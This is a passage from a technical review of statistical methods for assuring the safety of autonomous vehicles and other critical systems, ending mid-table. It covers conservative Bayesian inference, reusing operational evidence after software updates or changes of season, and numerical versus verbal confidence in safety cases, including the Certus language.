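Operation starts on a small scale. Engineers begin with a prior confidence that the self-driving function has no dangerous design faults, and so zero probability of causing a mishap. They assume nothing about how often a faulty system would fail. After a period without mishaps, conservative Bayesian inference gives the lowest probability, consistent with this prior, that a future period will also be free of mishaps. The "confidence horizon" is the future period over which this probability stays above a chosen level.

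With a prior confidence of 90%, operation without a mishap supports at least 94% confidence that none will occur over five times as much future operation. One mishap-free vehicle-year therefore supports this confidence for the next five vehicle-years. If those are also mishap-free, the total of six supports it for another 30.

The 94% assumes the least favorable failure rate, which is about 0.37 mishaps per vehicle-year after one vehicle-year without a mishap. A faulty system with this rate has a 69% chance of completing the first vehicle-year without a mishap, so doing so lowers the probability that the system is faulty only from 10% to about 7.1%. A faulty system then has an 84% chance of causing a mishap in the next five vehicle-years, so the overall probability of a mishap is 0.071 × 0.84, or about 6%. A lower rate would make a mishap in those five vehicle-years less likely, and a higher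 rate would make a mishap-free first vehicle-year less likely.

As in Zhao and colleagues' study, most of the confidence comes from the prior. Before it has driven a mile, a system with a 90% probability of being fault-free has at least a 90% chance of never having a mishap. The year without mishaps adds four percentage points. For the same reason, the 6% risks do not add up from stage to stage. The chance of a mishap across all stages, as estimated at the start, is at most 10%.

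Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence different extensions require:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The prior confidence needed that a system is fault-free is lower when the planned increase in driving distance is small. Someone who gives the system a 50% chance of being fault-free can still be 95% confident that it will drive another fifth of the distance already covered without failure. For a hundredfold extension, the required prior is almost the same as the confidence sought, because the driving record is too short to contribute much.

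### How fast a fleet can grow

The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner than a fleet of constant size. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. Reaching k + 1 times the past operation then takes √(k + 1) times the period since production began, so the horizon is √(k + 1) − 1 times that period. For k = 5 this factor is 1.45, so one failure-free year supports about another year and a half of driving.

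In one example, five pilot vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap. With a prior of 0.92, these 120 vehicle-months support 95% confidence in another 600 without a mishap. The five vehicles would take ten years to accumulate those 600, but that horizon drops to 10 months if a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month. Adding three vehicles a month at first and ten a month after a year keeps it above 15 months. The company can therefore choose a production rate that leaves enough time for a decision before the horizon ends.

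Bishop and colleagues think a safety monitor might be free of faults in machines that work in simple surroundings, such as a self-driving truck in an open-face mine or a driverless metro train. They do not expect fault-free monitors in cars sold to the public, so for those they use the weaker belief that the accident rate is very low, which has nearly the same effect over short distances. Suppose engineers are 80% sure that a test car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometers, and require 90% confidence in each step. One car drives for a month, then three cars, then nine. The nine can continue for another 4.3 months. At 10,000 km per car per month, this approximation is good for about the first 100 vehicle-months.

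A single mishap ends the procedure, because it proves that the system is not fault-free. This is sensible early on, since one serious accident in the first 100,000 km is alarming if the target is one per 100 million km. Later it is too harsh, because a car that exactly meets the target has a 10% chance of an accident within about 10 million km and a 50% chance within 70 million km. Salako and Muhammad's newer result covers records with failures, but it requires more prior beliefs. After a failure, their least favorable prior puts all the weight from the lowest range of failure probabilities at zero. A system with zero failure probability could not have failed, so confidence in that range no longer helps.

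### Koopman's objection

Koopman rejects bootstrapping, which means using accident-free operation to justify more operation. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), the abstract of a lecture, Koopman argues that bootstrapping exposes people on public roads to undue risk, whether it relies on accumulated miles alone, "probably perfect" arguments or the phased release of software updates. In the slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), Koopman concludes that "safety testing" without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping won't fix this. Koopman proposes bootstrapping on the safety case as a potentially better alternative.

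The mathematics supports Koopman on evidence from miles alone. If the prior confidence that a system is fault-free is zero, Bishop and colleagues' formula gives zero confidence in failure-free driving over any future period, however long the system's failure-free record. Their method requires a reason to trust the system before it drives, which has to come from design, verification and simulation, the usual contents of a safety case.

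The objection to "probably perfect" arguments is harder to answer, because the method starts from just such an argument. The danger is greatest at the beginning. In a later talk, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a new aircraft whose developers have proved that the chance of a mishap is at most one in a million per flight. If people are 90% sure that the proof is right, and know nothing about the risk if it is wrong, the bound for the first flight is

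0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 1

or about one in ten. After 1,000 safe flights, the bound for the next one is about 1 in 25,000, but somebody has to be on board for those 1,000 flights.

Bishop and colleagues propose a "backup" argument, a more modest claim that holds with high confidence even if the main proof is wrong. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that the risk is no more than one in 1,000 if the proof is wrong. The upper bound on the risk for the first flight then falls from one in ten to about one in 900. A backup argument helps most at the start, when the first passengers or road users would otherwise bear the risk, and loses its effect as safe operation accumulates.

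Another reply is to define a mishap more broadly. Bishop and colleagues allow it to include any violation of a set safety envelope, even if nobody is hurt. A near miss then stops the expansion, much as an SPI violation would reopen the safety case under UL 4600. However, near misses are harder to record reliably than serious accidents, which appear in official logs.

There is still dispute over whether the prior can be trusted and who may accept the risk. Bishop and colleagues treat the first question as a separate problem, but they cite two systems that had serious faults despite expensive verification. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. If the right prior is 50% instead of 90%, one failure-free vehicle-year leaves up to a 35% chance of a mishap in the next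 five, rather than 6%. Strigini says the method allows decisions that limit the risk to the public, while the company remains exposed to groundings and recalls if it is badly wrong. This is true only if the regulator has set the prior no higher than the evidence justifies.

Koopman's criticism of phased updates is also strong, because the formulas assume that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues would count miles driven by an earlier version only if engineers can convincingly show that the update did not make the car less safe. Without such evidence, a company that updates its software every month can base its next expansion on at most one month of failure-free operation.

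## Autonomous-vehicle records after a change or with missing detail

Conservative Bayesian inference treats engineers' prior beliefs cautiously but uses the operating record as given. Two studies from August 2026 examine weaker records, one where the log may not show what kind of failure occurred and one where the car collected its record in different driving conditions.

### Judging a safety monitor's decisions

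*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that checks the movements planned by a car's main driving software. The monitor either allows a plan or intervenes, for example by braking. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false alarm) or by allowing a plan it should have stopped (a missed danger).

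Each decision counts as one trial, however many camera images went into it. For every decision, the car logs the software version, the monitor's input and the driving conditions. Engineers then select one version and one set of conditions, such as city intersections on dry days at 10 to 15 meters per second. In the paper's invented example, 50,000 such decisions include two false alarms and two missed dangers.

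Afterwards, engineers have to establish what the monitor should have done, using a rule that they fixed in advance and that ignores the monitor's own score. If the monitor allowed the plan and nothing else interfered, the recording shows whether danger followed. If the monitor braked, the recording shows only what happened after braking, and a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers then have to work out what would have happened without the intervention. This usually takes a simulation, which has to predict how other road users would have reacted to a car that kept going.

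Every false alarm is an intervention, so the number of false alarms depends on these simulations. If the simulated drivers are too good at avoiding collisions, engineers will label some necessary braking as a false alarm. Most missed dangers are visible in the recording, unless a human driver or another safety system stepped in. Salako and Muhammad assume that the labels are correct.

### When the log omits the type of failure

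A simpler log might record four failures in 50,000 decisions but not their types. Anywhere from zero to four of them could then be missed dangers. The 95% upper bound on the probability of a missed danger would be about 60 per million decisions if none were and 183 per million if all four were.

Salako and Muhammad show that missing types can matter even for a claim about the total failure probability, which counts both types equally. Their four theorems each give the lowest confidence in such a claim that is consistent with the engineers' beliefs. The theorems differ in what the log contains and in whether engineers can justify a minimum failure probability, below which no real monitor could go, for each type or only for the total:

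| | Minimum for the total only | Minimum for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Log gives only the number of failures | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 |
| Log gives the type of each failure | Theorem 3 | Theorem 4 |

The numerical cases reuse the values from Zhao and colleagues' driving example, with decisions in place of miles. Engineers are 90% sure that the monitor fails at most 1.09 times in 10 billion decisions, and the minimum failure rate is one in 10¹⁵ decisions. All four theorems require the same number of decisions for 95% confidence while there are no failures, but the required numbers differ after one failure.

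Under Theorem 3, confidence falls to zero and never recovers. Suppose the failure was a false alarm. The engineers' beliefs allow for the possibility that every monitor good enough to meet the target fails only by missing dangers. If so, a single false alarm proves that this monitor is not good enough, and no number of later successes can change that. Under Theorem 1, engineers with the same beliefs who do not know the type of failure would conclude that further failure-free operation can restore their confidence.

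Theorem 4 avoids this extreme because the beliefs it uses include a minimum for each type. Theorem 2 uses the same beliefs without the types. For each theorem, the next table shows how many further failure-free decisions would restore 95% confidence in the claim that the record supported before the failure. The paper plots these results as curves, and the table gives numbers calculated from its formulas.

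| Failure-free decisions before the failure | Further decisions needed, type unknown | Further decisions needed, type known |
|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 1.42 billion | 1.50 billion |
| 10 billion | 56 billion | 162 billion |
| 900 billion | 9 billion | 14,000 billion |

The missing detail hardly matters in the first row, but in the last row the simpler log makes recovery look about 1,500 times easier than it is. A longer record supports a stricter claim, and after 900 billion decisions the claim is almost as strict as the target. If engineers don't know the type of failure, the main alternatives are a monitor that just meets the target and one that just misses it. Both fail at nearly the same rate, so one failure is only weak evidence for either. If engineers know the failure was a false alarm, they also have to consider a monitor that meets the target but almost never raises false alarms.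 Such a monitor would be unlikely to produce this failure, so the failure is strong evidence against the claim.

Few companies will have such a record soon. At ten decisions per second, one car driving day and night would need about 2,900 years to make 900 billion decisions, and 10,000 cars would need more than three months. The gap also depends on very weak beliefs about each type, but stronger beliefs would not remove it. If engineers could justify a minimum of one in 10¹² for each type, a thousand times higher, the 14,000 billion would fall only to about 5,700 billion.

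Engineers who don't know whether each failure was a false alarm or a missed danger can still calculate the confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. Salako and Muhammad prove that this method keeps the result conservative, but the result can be useless, since the lowest confidence under the beliefs of Theorem 3 is zero.

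### Doubt about independence

All four theorems treat decisions as independent, although consecutive decisions often concern the same car ahead. Salako and Muhammad build doubt about this assumption into the calculation, following Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022). They model the decisions as a Markov chain, in which the result of one decision can affect the next, and engineers state how sure they are that the decisions are independent. In their example, the claim is that the failure probability is at most 1%, and the record contains no failures.

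Confidence rises at first as the failure-free record grows, whether or not there is doubt that failures are independent. If there is any doubt, confidence later falls and approaches zero, because a long record without failures may only mean that conditions have stayed easy. Suppose a monitor works perfectly for 490,000 decisions on average and then fails for about 10,000 in a row. Its failure probability is 2%, twice the limit, but it has a 96% chance of completing 10,000 decisions without a failure. If failures were independent, that chance would be practically zero.

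The ordinary calculation was the most optimistic in this test. Its results stay close to the others over a longer record if engineers have strong reasons to believe both that decisions are independent and that the monitor meets its target. Engineers can compare the curves to see how long a record they can use before the independence assumption matters.

### Winter evidence for summer driving

Salako and Muhammad's results apply only between software updates and changes in operating conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, examine what happens to a record when the conditions change. For example, a company may want to use a car's record of driving in a city through autumn and winter without a failure to support a claim about spring and summer. The software and the roads stay the same, but the mix of rain, darkness,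 glare and traffic differs.

Their method relies on a belief called "no worse than the existing system". Engineers state how confident they are that the change has not raised the failure probability. Similar ideas are common in regulation. French railway law requires changes to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to existing ones. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) write in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that nobody had previously expressed these ideas mathematically.

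In the example, each trial is a driving scenario. Engineers are 80% sure that the car fails in at most one winter scenario in 10,000, and 80% sure of the same for summer. They are also 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The claim is that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the published confidence in this claim is 0.844 without winter evidence and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. The paper also reports that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

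The paper omits the proof, and its confidence values are too high to be guaranteed minimums for these three beliefs. The following prior satisfies all three:

| Prior weight | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter |
| 10% | 1 (always fails) | 1 in 10,000 |

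With 200 summer scenarios, this prior gives a confidence of 0.827 without winter evidence and 0.847 with 1,000 winter scenarios. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, had already proved that a prior of this form is the least favorable once there is winter evidence. By this calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones, not far from the published 120, but raise confidence by only two percentage points rather than five or six.

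### How good news can lower confidence

The same prior leads to strange results as the winter record grows. These figures again assume 200 failure-free summer scenarios:

| Failure-free winter scenarios | Lowest confidence in the summer claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 |
| 1 | 0.807 |
| 1,000 | 0.847 |
| 2,200 | 0.858 |
| 10,000 | 0.755 |
| 30,000 | 0.294 |

The first winter success rules out the last row of the prior, in which winter driving always fails but summer driving is safe, so confidence drops. Further successes make the third row less likely, and confidence rises. But they also make the second row more likely, in which winter is perfectly safe and summer is slightly too dangerous, and eventually this row outweighs all the others.

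The three stated beliefs allow the second row, though hardly anyone would believe it. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) excludes it with a stronger belief, "unconditional improvement". Engineers must now be 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, however low the winter failure probability turns out to be. In the paper's own example, more evidence from before the change then always increases confidence. As the earlier record grows, confidence approaches the value given by the basic formula of conservative Bayesian inference, counting only the trials after the change. In that formula, the confidence that the change did no harm replaces θ, the prior confidence in the design goal. In the seasonal example, even an endless winter record raises confidence at the start of summer only from 80% to 90%, which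 is equivalent to about 900 summer scenarios. Once the winter record is long enough, engineers gain more from better evidence about the change than from more winter driving.

### Discarding, keeping or discounting the old record after an update

The 2026 study leaves software updates to future work, but several earlier papers apply the same constraint to updates. The strictest policy is to discard the old record. Salako and colleagues note that IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too severe, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. According to Aghazadeh Chakherlou's *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* (2024), other guidelines allow assessors to reuse the old evidence but do not specify how much weight to give it.

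Zhao and colleagues calculate the weight for a car whose old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. They ask how far the new version must drive, also without a fatality, to support 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. They assume 90% prior confidence that the old version meets its design goal, but no such confidence for the new version. The last column adds that confidence for the new version, using the later formulas of Salako and colleagues. All the numbers are recalculated except the first column's values for 100%, 99% and 80%.

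| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed, design-goal belief for the old version only | New miles needed, design-goal belief for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 11 million |
| 95% | 73 million | 47 million |
| 80% | 170 million | 81 million |

Engineers can justify keeping the whole record only if they are certain that the update did no harm (first row). Even 1% doubt adds 11 to 19 million miles of driving. Discarding the record and assessing the new version separately takes 69 million miles, if engineers can justify the 90% prior confidence for that version. With this record, partial reuse reduces the driving needed only if they are more than about 92% sure that the update did no harm, even when they hold the design-goal belief for both versions.

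Including the old version's driving record can require more driving than ignoring it, because a very safe old version may have been replaced by a new one that is slightly too dangerous. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the results with and without the old record, but warn that discarding knowledge may be unwise. A company should not choose a calculation just because it requires less driving. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to select beliefs because they give the most favorable result.

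Operational evidence from before a change is most useful soon after the change. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024) find in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* that it can contribute substantially to reliability predictions while there is little experience with the new version.

Another shortcut is to use the probability distribution for the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues show that this is optimistic even if the new version is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about 1,000 per million demands. After 100,000 failure-free tests of the new system, the shortcut gives an expected failure probability of 9 per million, but the true worst case is 26 per million. The worst case is higher because an improvement may have turned a very bad system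 into a mediocre one, which is more likely to pass the tests. If engineers are only 90% sure that the new system is no worse, the worst case is 114 per million, and no amount of failure-free testing can bring it below 86 per million.

### Evidence that a change did no harm

The record from before a change contains no information about the new situation, so it cannot show that the new situation is no worse. A short record from after the change provides too little evidence to show this. The judgment has to come from an analysis of the change itself and from experience with similar changes.

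For the change of season, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest using weather statistics, traffic measurements, route data and expert assessment. In their example, 14% of winter scenarios are adverse, compared with 9% in summer. These figures support the view that summer is safer, but the 90% is not calculated from them and remains a judgment.

The comparison also depends on a complete list of adverse conditions. Suppose the car fails in 10 of every 100,000 adverse scenarios and in 1 of every 100,000 others. The overall rate is then 2.26 per 100,000 in winter and 1.81 in summer. But suppose 3% of summer scenarios involve a low sun, which nobody classified as adverse, and the car fails in 30 of every 100,000 of those scenarios. The summer rate becomes 2.68, higher than in winter, although the company's statistics still show fewer adverse scenarios in summer. A log that records the conditions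 of each scenario would let engineers check the failure rates directly, at least for conditions that also occur in winter.

For software, the strength of the argument depends on the kind of change. Salako and colleagues describe adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If the monitor works as intended, the new system can fail only in situations where the old one also failed, which supports a claim of unconditional improvement. Correcting known faults gives a similar but weaker argument, since corrections sometimes introduce new faults. If a company builds a replacement with better methods, it can argue only that such replacements are usually better. This supports the ordinary "no worse" belief, under which a very good record for the old system can count against the new one.

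Retraining a neural network is harder to justify, because it can change the network's behavior in situations the developers didn't mean to affect. A better average score is not enough to justify it. Suppose the old driving software makes 100 dangerous errors in a million kilometers and the safety monitor catches 95 of them. After retraining, the software makes only 50 over the same distance, but they are of a kind the monitor detects less reliably, and it catches 40. The number of uncaught errors has doubled from 5 to 10. The analysis therefore has to cover the whole car, including the monitor.

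The remaining number can come from experience with earlier updates. If 5 of a company's last 100 comparable updates made its cars less safe, it can reasonably start with 95% confidence that the next one will not. However, the company can count harmful updates only if it can detect them, and a single version may not drive far enough to reveal a change in the rate of fatal accidents. The company would then have to use more frequent failures, such as missed pedestrians, and argue separately that an update that does not increase these failures does not increase fatal accidents.

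## Certus and the dispute over numerical confidence

When operational data changes the confidence in one claim, engineers still have to work out how this affects confidence in the top claim, because the decision to keep operating depends on it. Suppose a braking system is safe only if its camera detects pedestrians and its brakes then stop the car in time. The engineers have 0.95 confidence in the first sub-claim and 0.90 in the second. Their combined confidence is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 if the sub-claims are independent, and at least 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85 if the engineers don't know how they are related. It is exactly 0.85 when the sub-claims are never both false, because the doubts of 5% and 10% then add up to 15%.

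With two well-supported claims, the choice of formula hardly matters, but with ten it does. Suppose that the top claim needs ten sub-claims, each with a confidence of 0.95, and that a month of field data lowers one of them to 0.60:

| Relationship between the doubts | Top claim before | Top claim after |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide (lowest possible value) | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| They are independent | 0.60 | 0.38 |
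| They coincide as far as possible (highest possible value) | 0.95 | 0.60 |

An operator who stops the fleet when confidence falls below 0.3 would stop it in the first case and keep it running in the other two. Which row applies depends on why the engineers doubt the claims. If all ten claims rely on the same simulator, one flaw in it could undermine them all, so the doubts largely overlap.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had to choose how to combine their confidence in three steps supporting a claim that a developer takes a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. They were 48% confident that monitoring detects new kinds of cyber attack within a day, 81% confident that engineers then revise the safety case within five days, and 56% confident that the system goes offline a day later. Multiplying these figures gives 22% confidence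 in the claim, while adding up the doubts leaves zero confidence because they total 115%. Multiplication is exact here because each percentage already assumes that the previous step has worked.

### A known hazard that barely lowers the result

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, and one uses weighted averages. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then varied them until the results became implausible. They found counterexamples for nine techniques, including an early technique by Denney, Pai and Habli. The other three had no published example that the researchers could reproduce or usefully vary.

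One counterexample involves operating data. It uses a technique by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee, which rates how far the evidence is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. The top claim is that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all 21 identified hazards. Formal proofs show that the design eliminates 20 of them. The last hazard is catastrophic, and its probability must stay below one in a million. A fault tree analysis and tests support this, but the operating history then shows that it occurs far more often than the limit allows.

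| | Sufficient | Insufficient | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 20 eliminated hazards | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Last hazard, before the operating history | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| Last hazard, after the operating history | 0.326 | 0.660 | 0.014 |
| Top claim, before | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Top claim, after | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

The technique averages the hazards with equal weights, so the top claim's new rating is (20 × 0.800 + 0.326)/21, or 0.777. Its inventors rejected an argument when uncertainty was very high compared with sufficiency. Uncertainty is not that high here, so the safety case passes even though the record contradicts it.

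If these ratings were probabilities, the result would be impossible. The claim that all 21 hazards are under control cannot be more probable than the claim about any one of them, so its probability could not exceed 0.326. Multiplying the ratings would keep the result within this limit but would be of little use, because twenty ratings of 0.8 multiply to about 0.01 even before any unfavorable evidence arrives. Under UL 4600's true-or-false rule, the claim about the last hazard would immediately count as false.

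Another counterexample to the same technique overstates how much the result depends on how engineers count hazards. One of the twenty proofs turns out to be worthless, which lowers the top claim's value to 0.765. If engineers then describe the other nineteen eliminated hazards as a single broad one, Graydon and Holloway report a fall to 0.079. But they divided the sum for the three remaining hazards by 21. Dividing by three gives 0.555, which is still lower than 0.765 but a much smaller drop than they reported.

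Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the techniques work, and found empirical studies for only two. In one study, 31 master's students assessed example arguments, but the researchers used the same answers to tune the technique and to test it. In the other, 21 safety experts saw a presentation and gave their opinions. Thirteen agreed the technique would make assessments more accurate and nobody disagreed, but none of the experts had data on its accuracy.

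A counterexample shows that a technique can mislead, but not how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect technique might still beat the alternatives, and they ask its proponents to prove it. They propose checking whether different people reach similar results for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Until such evidence exists, they see no justification for using these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy or keep operating.

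### Checking the logic before calculating

Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a method that they show escapes these counterexamples. In their framework, Assurance 2.0, engineers first make sure that each claim follows from its sub-claims and resolve any defeaters. Only then do they calculate confidence, with a formula that depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. For confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, the results differ widely:

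| Relationship between the two sub-claims | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both must hold, dependence unknown | 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 | 0.85 |
| Both must hold, independent | 0.95 × 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Each covers half of the risk | Average | 0.925 |
| The weaker one adds nothing new | Maximum | 0.95 |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.995 |

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend the first two formulas. They now restrict them to special cases, because the formulas always gave very low confidence in the top claim, and the result hardly depended on the structure of the argument. The last row applies, for example, when testing and automatic code analysis both show that a program has no unreachable code, since that claim is false only if both methods are wrong.

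Engineers then multiply the result by their confidence that the step is sound, in this case that the two methods are independent. If they are 90% sure of this, 0.995 becomes 0.896. That is less than the 0.95 from testing alone, so adding the code analysis has lowered confidence. This is too pessimistic if the only risk is that the methods overlap. Even if they overlapped completely, the tests would support the claim at 0.95. Weighting the two cases by their probability gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 0.99.

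Multiplying confidences solves one of the problems that Graydon and Holloway found. In a technique based on Bayesian networks, when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. With Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, it would fall from 89.9% to 0.09%.

The formula does not solve the problem with the 21 hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby also average over hazards, and they acknowledge that their method isn't very sensitive to one weak sub-claim among many. The earlier logical check is what deals with the counterexample. If the operating history contradicted a claim, the claim would fail this check, and engineers would have to correct the safety case before calculating anything.

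This is a good answer for a case that people review before deployment. But if software updates the case from live data, something has to trigger the logical check during operation, and Bloomfield and Rushby give no confidence level at which a claim stops counting as true. An SPI with a threshold could provide that trigger. Without one, if confidence in one of 21 equally weighted claims fell from 0.95 to 0.70, confidence in the top claim would fall by only about 0.01.

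An average is the right formula for some claims, such as one about a detector's overall success rate in rain and clear weather. It is the wrong formula for the claim that every hazard is under control, because a single uncontrolled hazard makes that claim false.

Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute confidence values for higher-level claims and recommend using the values for comparisons. Engineers might compare them to decide which part of an argument needs more evidence, or how much cheaper the evidence can be for a less critical component.

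### Certus: belief in words

In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) replace exact numbers with verbal levels of belief. They ask why a confidence of 0.93 should be acceptable when 0.92 is not, and worry that a non-expert will read 0.93 as a 7% chance of system failure. Certus is a small programming language in which engineers state how strongly they believe each piece of evidence and write rules for passing belief up to the top claim.

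Each level is a fuzzy set, so a number can belong to it partly. In Diemert and Weber's example, values from 0.6 to 0.8 belong fully to "high", and membership declines gradually on both sides, reaching zero at 0.5 and 0.9. The version in Diemert's 2026 dissertation has nine levels: "reject", "very opposed", "opposed", "skeptical", "uncertain", "low", "high", "very high" and "certain". Because "uncertain" is the middle level, "low" means weak belief that a claim is true, and "skeptical" means weak belief that it is false.

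The dissertation adds indicators to the rules. Its example is an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The top claim is that the cruise control does not make the car less safe while it is switched off. One sub-claim is that it can affect the car only through the brakes and engine torque. A defeater suggests that it might also disturb the car's electronics in unintended ways. The manufacturer counts reports of such disturbances from its fleet, and this rule turns the count into a belief:

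*If there are more than ten reports, belief in the defeater is "very high"; otherwise it is "skeptical".*

Further rules carry the change upward:

| | 11 reports | 8 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Defeater: the cruise control disturbs the electronics | Very high | Skeptical |
| Sub-claim: it acts only through brakes and torque | Very opposed | Uncertain |
| Top claim: it does no harm while switched off | Very opposed | Uncertain |

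A reader can see from this rule why the top claim's level changed, which is harder with a Bayesian network. The rule also avoids the 21-hazard problem, because the top claim takes the lower of its two sub-claims' levels unless belief in the sub-claim about brakes and torque is at least "high".

But the rule's result depends entirely on whether the count passes a threshold. Ten reports leave the top claim uncertain and eleven make it very opposed, although a difference of one report could easily be due to chance. If reports arrive independently at an average of ten per window, the count exceeds ten in 42% of windows. If the average is 15, the rule gives no warning in 12% of windows. The dissertation also describes the window as twelve months in one place and 30 days in another, which changes the permitted rate twelvefold. The count isn't adjusted for exposure either, so a manufacturer that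 doubles its fleet can expect twice as many reports even if its cars are just as safe.

In this example, even with no reports, the defeater stays at "skeptical" and the top claim can't rise above "uncertain". To raise confidence in the claim further, engineers would have to add evidence or write another rule.

### A ventilator with invented field data

Diemert also tried Certus on a larger safety case for the software of gVent, a low-cost ventilator that a Canadian team designed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The team stopped at a prototype, so Diemert invented the operating data and some of the evidence. In the scenario, 100 ventilators run half the time and hospitals report every 45 days, so each report adds 54,000 device hours.

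One indicator tracks how often the software runs out of memory. More than one failure per million hours counts as a warning and more than ten as danger. Belief in the corresponding defeater changes as follows:

| Report | Failures so far | Device hours | Failures per million hours | Belief in the defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 54,000 | 0 | Very opposed |
| Second | 1 | 108,000 | 9.3 | Low |
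| Third | 2 | 162,000 | 12 | Very high |

Later in the scenario, belief in the top claim falls below "high", the level that Diemert requires for deployment and operation. The developers warn hospitals, correct the fault and rerun only some of the tests. Certus then blocks the new release, because some rules lower belief when a required document is missing. For example, belief in the code inspection is "low" with a report and "reject" without one. The developers can release the software only after completing the remaining checks. This is a practical way to prevent old test results from supporting a new version, as long as someone removes the outdated documents from the safety case.

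The indicator rule handles missing data badly. Before the first ventilator enters service, the failure rate is recorded as zero, so the rule gives "very opposed", a strong belief that there is no memory problem. The first report hardly justifies that belief either. By the 3/n rule, 54,000 hours without a failure show only that the rate is below about 56 per million, and that bound is well above the danger threshold. Showing that the rate is below one per million would take about three million hours without a failure, or nearly seven years with this fleet. Certus can combine several conditions in one rule, so engineers could keep the defeater at "uncertain" until the fleet has run for enough hours.

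The case study also brings back averaging, since half of the 66 steps in the ventilator case use Certus's default rule. This rule scores the levels from −4 for "reject" to +4 for "certain", averages the sub-claims and rounds toward zero. If twenty hazards are at "very high" (+3) and one is at "reject", the average is (60 − 4)/21 = 2.67, which rounds down to 2, or "high". A safety case with one uncontrolled hazard would therefore reach the ventilator's deployment level. Certus also has a built-in rule that takes the minimum and would return "reject", but engineers have to choose it.

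### What each form of confidence preserves

Numbers make an update repeatable. Two engineers who start with the same prior and data get the same posterior, and they can compare confidence across months or software versions. Numbers also keep small declines visible. If confidence fell from 0.78 to 0.62 over a year, both values would still belong fully to "high", so an engineer who saw only the word would miss the decline.

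Like a numerical method, Certus is repeatable once its rules exist, because software evaluates them. Developing the rules and thresholds requires judgment, as does choosing the priors and weights of a numerical method. The 2025 version also still uses exact numbers to decide which of two levels is higher. It calculates a position for each fuzzy set, which is 0.7 for "high".

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a historical failure of each kind. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Certus reduces ambiguity by defining its words, but it reduces misplaced trust in estimates only if people treat its output as a summary of judgments that may be wrong.

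### How much work the methods take

Graydon and Holloway doubted that engineers could apply the techniques to a full-sized safety case. One technique needs nine probabilities and a table for every step of reasoning, and a large argument can have thousands of steps and pieces of evidence. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated the effort for three methods. They modeled an argument with 357 elements, close to the average of six published cases:

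| | Certus | Bayesian network | Dempster-Shafer |
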